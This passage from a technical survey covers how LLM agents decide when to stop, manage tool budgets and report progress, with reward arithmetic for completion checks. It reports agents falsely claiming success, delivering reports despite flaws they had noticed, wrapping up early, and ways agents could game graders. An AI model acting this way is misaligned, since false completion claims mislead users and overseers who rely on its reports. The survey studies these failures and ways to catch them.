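Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% when the right choice was to act and 59.1% when it was to abstain. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model without this gap. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task only asked for information.

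These agents wrongly acted more often than they wrongly stopped. Training that rewards only completed tasks could make this imbalance worse, because a justified refusal would earn the same reward as a failure. One way to counter this is to include training conversations where a tool is missing and the agent is rewarded for asking for clarification, as Abdelaziz and colleagues do.

### Reporting progress

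Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the signals that end a run, also tested whether models can accurately report their progress. In τ²-bench, they required models to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They determined the correct label from the state of the simulated service. That state doesn't show whether a model is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either label before the model's first action.

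Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always included it. Both were right in over 90% of cases before acting and about 88% after completion, but in only 5.8% to 11.5% during the work.

In most mid-task errors, the agent reported a stage it had already passed. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong labels were premature reports of completion. At those rates, roughly one in ten to one in six of all mid-task reports from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 would be false completions.

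Newer models erred in the safer direction. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were right in 74% to 100% of mid-task reports but only 48% to 64% of reports after completion. Their wrong reports after completion always named an earlier stage, so a framework that relied on these labels would let the agents run too long rather than stop them too early. The original software rejected all of GPT-6 Astra's labels because the model wrapped them in extra code, but the figures here ignore that formatting problem.

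The researchers then wrote 12 scripted scenarios, called StageIF, so that they could ask for a report at any point. The models often omitted the report or called a tool instead, and giving them the correct stage did not generally solve the problem. Some of the failures were therefore in following the reporting instruction, and these provide little evidence about whether the model could judge its progress.

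False completion claims became much more common when the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would handle the unfinished step. Across nine models, the share of reports or other replies that claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished. The experiment made both changes together, and an agent told that someone else will do the rest may reasonably think its own part is finished. Still, the result shows that a completion claim can depend on what the agent can do next as well as on what it has done. A nearly empty budget also limits what an agent can do next, but the researchers did not test that case.

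In live runs, agents that had to report a completion label solved 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runs ended when they replied without calling a tool. Of the runs that required a label, 22.7% ended because the label was missing and 1.6% ended with a false report of completion. The agents that had to report labels also had longer instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

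### Spending a budget across many tasks

An agent may also have to save part of its budget for tasks it hasn't seen. In *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), the budget is three reusable scripts that the agent can write, rather than a number of tool calls. Each session contains 60 maths problems of eight types, and a script earns a point for the current problem and for every later problem of the same type. Three types account for about 85% of the problems, so the agent should wait for a type to recur before writing a script for it.

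The researchers presented the same choice in four forms. The table shows how often the agents used up part of their budget on a type the first time they saw it:

| Model | Coloured balls | Maths problems, no code | Code required but not tested | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
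| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The models usually waited when choosing which colours of ball to keep, but hardly ever when they had to write scripts. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them hastier, but it was off in every form of the test.

In these sessions, committing early earned 34.6 points on average, compared with 43.0 for waiting until a type appeared twice. But the agents did not know how common each type was, and the design guaranteed a rare type among the first three problems. If every mix of types is equally likely, waiting earns 37.0 points and committing early earns 36.7, so writing a script at once was not clearly unreasonable. The stronger finding is that the same models changed their approach when the choice involved writing code.

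Wang and Xu also used reinforcement learning to teach an open Qwen model to wait. Its rate of early commitment in the ball game fell from 74% to 6%, and it still waited when coins or arrows replaced the balls. On maths problems, it was no more likely to wait than before training. This was a single training attempt, but it gives a reason to test an agent's budgeting on the kind of work it will actually do.

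### A planner instead of a trained habit

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue against training an agent to manage its budget. The prices and quality of tools change, and new tools appear, so habits learned in training go out of date. Retraining a large model each time would be expensive, and so would calling paid tools during training. They propose having a planner called INTENT manage the budget while the agent runs.

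When the agent proposes a call, INTENT simulates the rest of its plan as if every call worked. It then estimates the chance, ρ, that each call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps retrying a failed call, it will need 1/ρ attempts on average, so

expected cost = sum of (price / ρ) over the planned calls.

Suppose the plan has two calls, priced at 10 and 20, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.8. The expected cost is 10/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 45. With 40 left in the budget, the planner would block the first call and show the agent the costly plan so that it can look for another. A caution setting multiplies the cost estimate. With that setting at 0.8, the estimate would be 36, and the planner would allow the call.

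The researchers tested this on 765 tasks with invented tool prices between 5 and 50 and a budget of 50, less than the price of two average calls. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the tokens used relative to an agent with no cost information:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1%, 1.00× | 18.1%, 1.00× |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9%, 0.56× | 48.5%, 0.76× |
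| Search that drops unaffordable paths | 44.9%, 1.14× | 57.2%, 1.08× |
| BATS | 53.0%, 4.13× | 52.8%, 5.76× |
| INTENT | 63.8%, 1.70× | 76.0%, 2.40× |

With prices in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks. The last three methods never exceeded the budget, because software blocked any call that would. INTENT solved the most tasks, but its simulations use tokens that the tool budget doesn't count. INTENT is worth using when tools are expensive compared with tokens.

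The argument for training is that a trained agent can manage its budget without a second model simulating each plan. Lamb and colleagues' agents adapted to budgets stated in the prompt and did well with apps they had not trained on, and a prompt could state current prices in the same way. INTENT also needs updating, because it depends on models trained on records of past tool calls, although a few thousand records were enough for good results and the agent itself stays unchanged. However, Lamb and colleagues' agents still exceeded some budgets, and the failed transfer in Wang and Xu's experiment supports the concern that training may not carry over to new conditions. Liu, Tian and colleagues did not compare INTENT with an agent trained on budgets, so their results do not show which approach works better.

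INTENT also does nothing to prevent stopping early. It assumes that the agent has enough information when it decides to answer, and it judges plans only by their cost. A plan that leaves out a check is cheaper, so it is more likely to pass. Agents still solved more tasks with INTENT, so its benefits outweighed this weakness here, but a developer who uses such a planner needs a separate test of whether the work is complete.

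## Observations: early stops and false claims of completion

Agents doing ordinary work also decide when they have finished, and a few research groups have checked how often they are right. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count in *DeployBench*. They gave each of five models an empty cloud computer and asked it to install the software behind published research papers. The 51 tasks covered software ranging from image recognition to custom Linux kernels, with time limits of 10 to 60 minutes.

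After each run, a hidden program carried out a small version of an experiment from the paper, such as a few steps of training, and checked the output. The researchers had first installed everything themselves, and their installations passed all 51 checks, so every task was possible.

The agents failed 181 of their 255 runs. Of these failed runs, 79 reached their limit on time or steps, and the agent ended the other 102 itself. Each agent also had to write a report giving the status of its work as success, partial or failed.

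| Model | Tasks solved, of 51 | Failed runs that the agent ended | Of these, reported "success" | Of these, reported "partial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 of 25 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 of 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 of 37 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 of 45 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 of 47 | 17 | 20 |

Of the 102 runs, 60 ended with a false report of success. The three stronger models reported success every time they ended a failed run. Wang and colleagues also count the 32 "partial" reports as mismatches with the hidden check. That seems harsh, because a user who reads "partial" knows the work isn't finished. Those runs stopped early but didn't falsely claim completion.

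When agents ended a run themselves and claimed success, the claim was false at least half the time. They ended 59 successful runs, one of which reported only partial success, so at most 58 claims of success were true, while 60 were false. The false share was at least 12 in 31 for GPT-5.3-Codex and at least 5 in 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Newer models may do better. In the customer-service runs of the previous section, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 tended to report too little progress after finishing rather than too much before.

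### A real check of the wrong thing

In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent tested its work by running a real script, program or training command from the software it had installed, including all 32 runs by the three stronger models. These installations still failed the hidden check because the agent had tested the wrong thing, tested less than the task needed, or overlooked a specific requirement. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". In the other 16 runs, all by Grok-4.20 or GPT-5.4-Mini, the agent did no more than a shallow check, such as importing a package or printing a help message.

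In one example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. The agent wrote its own test, using a toy model with one of the method's special layers. The test passed, and the agent reported success and stopped. The hidden check ran the training script that came with the paper, on a real language model, with 64 examples and three training steps. The script crashed because the agent had not installed a package that the script requires but the toy test does not. Running the script would have taken a few minutes.

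This kind of failure is harder to notice than a skipped check. The log contains a test that ran and passed, so a developer counting verification steps would include it. Training that rewards running tests would reward it too.

The instructions were probably partly responsible for the 60 false reports. They were to "run a simple smoke test" (a quick trial to see whether something works at all), with a small demo suggested and the full experiments ruled out, so a toy test was close to what was requested. But according to the same instructions, someone would later run experiments in the finished environment, which was a reason to test what those experiments would need. A prompt to briefly run the paper's own script might have prevented some of the false reports, but all the runs used the same prompt, so the study cannot show how many.

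Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini also gave up more readily. After a failed command, Grok-4.20 stopped or went straight to its final report 36% of the time and GPT-5.4-Mini did so 13% of the time, compared with less than 4% for the other three models. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs averaged 5.8 minutes and its successful runs averaged 10.2 minutes, while the other four models spent longer on tasks they failed than on tasks where they succeeded.

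One task was to install SILT, a 2011 storage system that no longer compiles with modern libraries. GPT-5.4-Mini made the simple replacements, could not solve the hardest part, and stopped, reporting "partial". GPT-5.3-Codex completed the same task by writing 52 lines of compatibility code and changing eight other files. Useful work was clearly still possible when GPT-5.4-Mini stopped, but GPT-5.4-Mini may not have been able to do it. This makes any count of premature stops difficult, because whether more work would help depends on the agent doing it.

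### Finding the flaw and delivering the report anyway

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 research tasks, 70 open-ended and 30 with a numerical target, and gave each task to eight agents. Each agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it, with no human help. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps.

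To label the failures, three experts read the same 50 runs and revised their categories over five rounds. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge agent then labelled all 800 runs, with access to the code, data and logs as well as the report. Its kappa against the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a single call to a language model that read only the transcript.

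One Qwen3.7-max run stopped after four turns. The model spent about 65 seconds writing a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no code and produced no results, and there was no user to give an instruction. Fei and colleagues call this premature termination, which they define as giving up at the first sign of friction, although this run had not met any friction.

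In another run, the same model started several forecasting programs in the background, promised to check on them, and asked "What would you like me to focus on next?" The surrounding software killed the unfinished job, and the run produced nothing. The researchers classify this run separately, as a failure to interact with the environment, and trace it to a different root cause. But both runs ended with the agent handing over to an absent user, so a developer counting these handovers would have to combine labels from both categories.

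Premature termination and two other failures to change a plan together account for about 3% of the 12,712 labels in this study. In the most common failure, found in 660 of the 800 runs, the agent notices a serious flaw during its own review but delivers the report without fixing it.

In one such run, the agent compared ways to forecast the energy that a building needs for heating and cooling. Its report opened with the finding that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had learned so little that it was little better than always predicting the average. The agent wrote in its own review that the comparison was "uninterpretable", but left the opening unchanged. It could have retrained the network, or added a comparison with a basic forecast, which needed one line of code.

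A run like this goes through every stage and hands in every document, so its ending doesn't show that the agent stopped before making a repair it had already identified. Other runs left more obvious gaps. GLM-5.2 delivered one report whose review fields still read "To be filled in Stage F."

The figure of 660 may be too high. The judge had to write a section on every stage of every run, and software sent back any analysis that lacked depth, which could lead it to report more faults. It gave each run about 16 labels on average. On the 50 test runs, about one in seven of its labels were ones the experts had not given. Failures of this type also require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, and the experts found them harder to agree on than a mismatch between a report and a file. The paper doesn't give the judge's accuracy for each type of failure.

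Fei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models rather than to the software that runs them, because it appears in all eight agents. But each model ran in only one software package, and six of the eight used the same one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

### What other studies count as premature

An earlier classification, MAST (2025), covers systems in which several agents work together on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Fei and colleagues point out that it relies on the agents' messages and tool calls. It therefore misses failures that appear only in the files, such as a report that describes an experiment the code never ran. The definition of premature termination in the first section comes from a list of failures that Bi and colleagues based partly on MAST.

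Bi and colleagues also tested how well language models can identify the cause of a failure. They inserted faults, including early stops, into successful runs. The best model, GPT-5.1, identified the failure correctly in only 18% of cases when it worked from the run alone. Their own method, which first converts the run into a structured graph of reasoning steps and actions, was correct in 28% to 54% of cases. Because the researchers chose which faults to insert, their data can't show how common early stops are. These low accuracies are a reason to be careful with any frequency estimate based on one model's reading of a transcript.

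Other researchers use the phrase "premature commitment", but not always for the same error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses it for committing to an action too soon, which is different from ending a run too soon. The paper found 60 premature commitments in 540 runs of the simulated customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.1% to 16.5%. Nearly all of them occurred in the airline tasks, where the rate was 18.0% for GPT-4.1 and 20.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.8% for both in the retail tasks. The kind of task therefore mattered far more than the model. Language models asked to judge the runs mostly missed the problem. Judges about as capable as GPT-4.1 passed between 9 and 11 of the 11 cases that people had confirmed as premature commitments.

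*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) is about agents that settle on one reading of a task so early that they miss useful corrections. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared the model's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes its next word) at the fourth step of each run. The runs varied less in length where the hidden states were more alike (correlation −0.35), but this relation disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

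The measure detects agreement between runs and, as the paper stresses, cannot show whether the agent settled too soon. The agent was mostly right on 62 questions and mostly gave the same wrong answer on 21, yet its hidden states were about equally alike in both groups. The paper doesn't report how often the agent committed too early, but the 21 questions show that stopping a run once several attempts agree can mean accepting a wrong answer. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy didn't raise accuracy, which was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

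### Wrapping up before the window is full

Developers describe a different trigger. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's conversation fills that window as it works. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, after the company moved its coding agent, Devin, to that model, the model summarised its progress and rushed to finish tasks when it estimated that its window was nearly full. It took shortcuts or left work incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

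Cognition calls this "context anxiety". Its engineers added reminders to the prompt and found they needed them at both the beginning and the end. They got better results by switching on a trial version of the model with a one-million-token window but letting the agent use only 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had ample space and stopped taking shortcuts.

Anthropic, which makes the model, describes the same behaviour in an engineering post about agents that build whole applications. Its engineers first relied on compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so they had to use context resets instead, where a new agent starts with an empty context window and a file that describes the work so far and the next steps. Resets worked but made the system slower and more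 complicated, and used more tokens.

Compaction also frees space, so its failure is a little surprising. If the model's behaviour depended only on the space actually left, a shorter conversation should have helped nearly as much as a new one. The model may have estimated the remaining space poorly, as Cognition's observation suggests.

According to Anthropic, the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineers removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's later post *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further and reports that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post gives a rate for either model or explains what changed in training.

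Opus 4.5 could still finish without completing the work. In the application-building post, an engineer asked a single agent to build a program for designing and playing simple video games. The application looked complete, but when the engineer tried to play a game, nothing responded to the controls. The post also reports that in early attempts at reviewing such work, Claude found real faults, then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the result. Fei and colleagues saw something similar in research reports. The post's observations come from one engineer, who read the logs closely but gave no counts.

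### Which cause fits which observation

The model's belief that it is running out of space is the best supported of the possible causes, but only for Sonnet 4.5. Cognition changed what the model believed about its context window while keeping the usable space at 200,000 tokens, and the early stops went away. This is close to an experiment, but the company published no figures, and the trial version may have differed in other ways.

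The same explanation doesn't fit *DeployBench* well. GPT-5.4-Mini, which quit most often, read an average of roughly 30,000 tokens per step (its total input tokens divided by its number of steps). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which quit least often, read roughly 36,000. The last steps would be longer than average, but probably still well short of the 200,000 tokens that Cognition allowed. The shared prompt also mentioned no limit on tokens or time.

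Poor self-assessment explains more of those runs, especially the 32 in which the stronger models ran a real check and believed its result. It doesn't explain why an agent would call its own finding uninterpretable and publish it anyway, because that agent assessed the finding correctly and didn't act on the assessment. Better judgement would help an agent that tests the wrong thing, but an agent that ignores its own assessment needs an external safeguard, such as a completion check, to reject the report.

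The two Qwen3.7-max runs ended because the model has a habit of handing back to the user. Chat models learn to do a piece of work and then wait for a reply, which is reasonable when a user is present. But some frameworks end a run at any message without a tool call, so asking the user a question can end the run by accident. GitHub's automatic message in autopilot mode counters this habit. The *DeployBench* prompt told agents to write their report and finish if they became blocked, which may have made giving up look like the expected behaviour.

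Penalties for tool calls might have contributed to any of the behavior described here, but none of these studies demonstrates that they did. The training experiments show that a penalty can lead to call collapse. But *DeployBench* doesn't report how the developers trained the five models, and Fei and colleagues ran all their agents under fixed limits on time and tokens, which they acknowledge might have contributed to premature termination. The search agents that made 16 of their 200 allowed calls weren't penalized for calls during the test, but their models may have been penalized earlier in training.

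Neither Anthropic nor Cognition attributes early stopping to a penalty on resource use. Anthropic doesn't name any cause in training. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls in parallel early on and became more cautious as the context window filled, and took this as a sign that training had made the model aware of how many tokens its calls would produce. This is an outsider's guess, and a model can be aware of its token use without having been penalized for it. If a run fails in training whenever it overflows the window, the agent has a reason to finish before that point, even with no penalty on the tokens it uses within the window.

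The unrepaired research reports are consistent with training under a penalty. The task required a review, and an agent trained to save calls could carry it out and still skip the optional repair. If the review had been optional, the missing repairs would be some evidence against a penalty, because, as the theory section showed, a check is worth making only if the agent will also make the repair.

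Comparing different models won't resolve this, because they differ in ability as well as training. DeepSeek reportedly penalized resource use from the first action when it trained V4.1-Flash. Its V4-Pro had the fewest self-ended failures in *DeployBench*, but V4-Pro is a different model and was also one of the two most capable tested.

Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. If an agent keeps working when it believes its context window is larger, the perceived limit caused it to stop. If it completes the task when simply told to continue, it was probably handing back control out of habit. If it fixes the work only after seeing a failed test, it had misjudged its work. A cost penalty is harder to detect from outside because it could produce any of these responses. To detect one, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the penalty and one without,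 and count early stops and false reports on the same tasks.

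## Tests of completion checks, and how to pair them with a cost penalty

Before a run can end as a success, a completion check uses software to compare the agent's claim that it has finished with evidence the agent cannot simply write for itself, such as a test result or the contents of a database. Researchers tested several such checks in 2026, mostly without changing how the agents were trained. Their results show how many false completions a check can prevent and what drawbacks it has. It is less clear how to include a check in a training reward that also penalizes calls, and much of the answer has to come from arithmetic.

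### A certificate for each answer

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a check called Evidence-Carrying Termination, or ECT, for questions that an agent answers from tool results. Suppose a user asks for a shop's total sales in March. ECT then works in four steps:

1. Before the run, someone other than the agent writes a contract, which lists the required answers and the evidence each one needs. Here it asks for one number, the sum of three sales records for that shop and month.
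2. During the run, the surrounding software keeps a ledger of tool calls, with each call's result, whether it succeeded, and which shop and dates it covered.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. It claims a total of 420, cites three entries in the ledger, and names addition as the calculation.
4. A verifier, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, checks the certificate against the contract and the ledger.

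The verifier checks that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger, and that no required answer is missing. Each cited entry must exist, come from a successful call, and cover the right shop and month. The verifier then repeats the calculation. If the entries are 120, 160 and 140, they add up to the claimed 420 and the run can end as complete. If the agent had cited a February record or claimed 430, the verifier would return "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent could try again. A separate rule decides when the agent is stuck, because a failed check doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

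A valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from the recorded results. If the shop's records are wrong, or the contract leaves out the deduction for returned goods, a wrong answer still passes.

### Two tests of the certificate

Liu first tested the verifier on recorded snapshots of runs. Each of 36 synthetic tasks had one snapshot of a run with full support for its answer and eight snapshots of flawed runs. The flaws included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong entity, an altered value, and a tool error hidden behind a success message.

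| Check | Flawed runs accepted, of 288 | Finished runs refused, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 252 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full run | 56 | 18 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The critic core is the part of an existing agent program that decides whether the agent may stop. It accepted seven of the eight flawed runs for every task, using shortcuts that never call a language model, so the figure of 252 is weak evidence of how a careful reviewer would do. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full run, is a stronger comparison, but it rejected half of the finished runs and is no longer a recent model.

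ECT's design nearly guarantees its zero, because the eight flaws correspond to things the verifier checks, as Liu acknowledges. Removing either the repeated calculation or the check for missing answers let 36 flawed runs through, and removing the check on scope let 12 through.

The second study let agents act on the verifier's decision. Each of 24 new tasks had two starting states, one finished and one unfinished that the agent could still complete. Liu ran each task three times from each state with each check, and allowed four decisions and three more tool calls per run. The main analysis covers 22 of the tasks, or 66 runs from each kind of starting state with each check.

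| Check | Premature stops, of 66 unfinished starts | Supported completions, of 132 runs | Finished starts refused, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full run | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The controller is the program around the critic core, which gives a stuck agent one attempt to recover. The controller and ECT both accepted all 66 finished starts. If those all count as supported completions, ECT completed 31 of the unfinished starts and the controller 26. Compared with the controller, ECT therefore had 40 fewer premature stops, about five more completed tasks, and 35 more runs that ended without a claim of success. Most of the improvement came from fewer false claims of success, and only a little from completing more tasks.

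Before the study, Liu also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, meaning ECT would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in supported completion stayed above −10 points. The difference was +3.79 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.09, so ECT passed easily. The margin is generous, since a developer might not want a check that reduces supported completions by nine in every hundred tasks.

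Per run, ECT averaged 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Over the 132 runs, that comes to roughly 15,000 extra tokens for each premature stop it prevented. That figure would be higher in ordinary use if fewer than half of the runs were at risk of stopping early.

All the tasks had answers that a program could recompute exactly. For the auth.ts repair, a contract could require a passing result from the full test suite, recorded after the last edit. For a market-research report, someone would have to write down what makes it complete, and the verifier can't check a requirement that the contract omits. The study used one set of models and deterministic tools, and Liu reports no independent reproduction.

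### Other gates

Writing a contract takes work, so Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, has a language model write the tests. At the start of a run, the model turns the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a command that tests whether the step worked. Autopilot can mark the task done only after those commands have run and passed. Otherwise it records that it has stalled.

Deng proves that such a run can't end in a false success if three conditions hold. A passing test must mean that its step worked, no route to "done" may bypass the tests, and the tests must cover the whole goal. The third condition is the weakest because it depends on the model's plan. In one failure, the goal was a file named hello.py, but the plan tested for hellopy.py. The toy tests in *DeployBench* would break the same condition, because they ran properly but covered too little.

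Deng compared Autopilot with two systems that don't enforce such tests, on 20 small programming tasks and 50 software repairs. Each system made 1,050 runs.

| System | False claims of success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 0.95% | about 8% |
| Reflexion | 8.10% | 8.8% |
| StateFlow | 25.05% | 27.9% |

Autopilot made few false claims, but it also stalled 928 times. In 866 of those stalls, an audit rejected the plan before the agent had done anything, so the agent had no chance to claim success. A fairer measure is the share of success claims that were false, which was about 11% for Autopilot and nearly half for the other two. On the software repairs, though, Autopilot solved none, and all five of its success claims were false. Deng attributes the gap between Autopilot and StateFlow to the enforced tests, but the two also differ in the plan audit, so the comparison doesn't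 isolate the effect of the tests.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among three roles, usually played by the same model. A manager chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result. The auditor does not see the executor's reasoning and may not change the work. The manager can declare the task done only when the audited state meets the original request. It can also end a run as blocked or ask the user for help, so there is a proper way to handle impossible tasks.

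With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this arrangement raised success from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on command-line tasks. The executor also starts each subtask with an empty context window, which could explain part of the gain. Total token use rose to 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench but fell by 24% on the command-line tasks. On 17 game-related tasks, the arrangement more than tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by about a third. The researchers suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction. An audit can therefore reduce total token use if it prevents enough wasted work.

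Users' corrections can also supply requirements. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a complaint such as "clean temporary files before finishing" into a rule that software checks in later tasks. The first version of the paper, *Getting Better at Working With You*, called the system TRACE. In a test on 19 coding tasks, agents followed 54.0% of the applicable preferences when given only the text of the relevant rules, and 70.1% when the system also gave each rule explicit criteria and checked it. A check can return "unknown", which does not count as compliance. The system limits how often it asks for a revision, so a rule the agent can't satisfy can't keep a run going forever. The checks test whether the agent followed users' preferences, and an agent can pass all of them without completing the task.

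iCORE, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, applies a similar gate to teams of agents. It accepts a result only when validated work covers every required item. Compared with a version that recorded the same information but didn't intervene, it raised the weighted share of correct items by 15.1 points in controlled runs and 31.0 points with a real language model. That model had only half a billion parameters and chose from a fixed set of proposals, so the result says little about early stopping in capable agents.

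### What a false claim should cost

A gate applied after training can block a false claim, but it doesn't change the agent's habits. To change them, the outcome of the check has to affect the training reward. The simplest version pays

- 1 for a claim of completion that passes verification
- 0 for an honest report that the work is unfinished
- −k for a false claim of completion.

Suppose the agent has finished its work and is right with probability p. If it claims completion without checking, it earns p − k(1 − p) on average. If it first runs a perfect check, it can claim completion when the work is right and report it as unfinished when it is wrong. It then earns p, minus the cost of the check. Even if the agent cannot repair any errors, the check is therefore worth

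k × (1 − p).

When p is 0.8 and k is 1, an unchecked claim earns an average of 0.6 before the cost penalty and a checked one earns 0.8, so checking is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.2 to the penalty. When k is 0, both earn 0.8, so a check can raise the reward only if it leads to a repair. An ordinary success reward has a k of 0 because a failed run earns nothing whether or not the agent admits the failure.

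The formula assumes that the agent would otherwise claim completion. When p is below k / (1 + k), an agent that doesn't check does better to report the work as unfinished, so a check is worth only p. The table gives the largest cost penalty an agent should accept for a perfect check.

| Probability of being right | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
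| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In the theory section's example of finished work, the agent stopped testing at a price of 0.025 per call. A penalty for false claims, with k at 1, raises that limit to 0.10, because the work is wrong one time in ten and the tests take one call. Above 0.05 the agent no longer repairs the faults it finds, but it reports the work as unfinished, which is more useful to the user than a false claim.

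All this depends on the grader. If the grader detects only a share a of false claims, the others earn 1, and an agent that knows its work is wrong still gains by claiming success unless

a × (1 + k) > 1.

At k = 1, the grader must catch more than half of the false claims. A grader that catches only one in five requires k above 4. However, a high k makes uncertain agents report finished work as unfinished, especially if the grader sometimes rejects correct work.

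*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders on 450 runs that people had labelled. The first was a language model alone, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct. The second was a verifier that compares each action that changes something with a reference solution, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. The paper's other figures imply that the language model passed about a third of the failed runs, while the verifier passed fewer than one in a hundred. With p at 0.8 and k at 1, a perfect check is worth 0.2 under a perfect grader but only about 0.07 when that language model is the grader.

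Penalising false claims does not stop an agent from abandoning hard tasks. In the theory section's hard task, ten calls raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60. With a penalty of 0.06 per call and k = 1, doing the work and then testing it earns 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06. Guessing and then testing the guess earns 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The agent therefore guesses, and nine times out of ten the test shows that the guess is wrong and the agent truthfully reports that the task is unfinished.

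Training also carries a risk, because on tasks the agent never solves, the penalty is the only signal, and the agent can avoid it completely by immediately reporting "unfinished". Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. In their experiments, agents trained with a penalty but no outcome reward ended every training run with zero success.

### Joining the check to a cost penalty

There are at least four ways to combine verified completion with a cost penalty. None of the five completion checks above was used in training with a cost penalty, so the evidence for each combination comes from studies that tested only part of it.

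The first pays a thrift bonus only after verified completion:

reward = 1 + bonus × share of the budget left.

An honest report of failure still scores 0 and a false claim of success −k, so a quick failure scores no more than a slow one. But checks still reduce the bonus. With a bonus of 0.2 and a budget of ten calls, a two-call check lowers the reward by 0.04 when the work is right. If the work is right 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.036, and k must exceed 0.36 for the check to be worth making when the agent doesn't repair the errors it finds.

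OTC-PO, which rewards making fewer tool calls only when the answer is right, is a partial test of this design. It eliminated many calls, but its largest model eventually stopped using tools, and it had no separate penalty for a false claim. In groups where every run succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also train the agent to skip the check.

A second design exempts checks from the budget. The agent then has a reason to check whenever doing so might raise its reward, but the software needs a rule for what counts as a check. If test commands are exempt, an agent can put ordinary work inside a test script. The benchmark of Froger and colleagues uses a cleaner distinction when it scores agents. Actions that only read information are unlimited and carry no penalty, and the verifier evaluates only actions that change something. If a budget used this distinction, it would exempt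 nearly every check, but it would also let a research agent keep fetching hundreds of pages without penalty.

Abdelaziz and colleagues ran the closest training test of pairing completion checks with a cost penalty. They let the agent make some extra calls without a penalty, which seemed to help, but the allowance covered calls of any kind, and they didn't count completion checks.

A third design gives checks a separate allowance, for instance 20 calls for the work and three for testing it. The agent then gains nothing by skipping a test, and it can't test forever. Ma and colleagues use a similar split without training. Their executor has up to 1,800 seconds per round and their auditor 300, and the executor can't use the auditor's time because the two are separate roles. The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, so a realistic allowance for checks may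 have to be fairly large.

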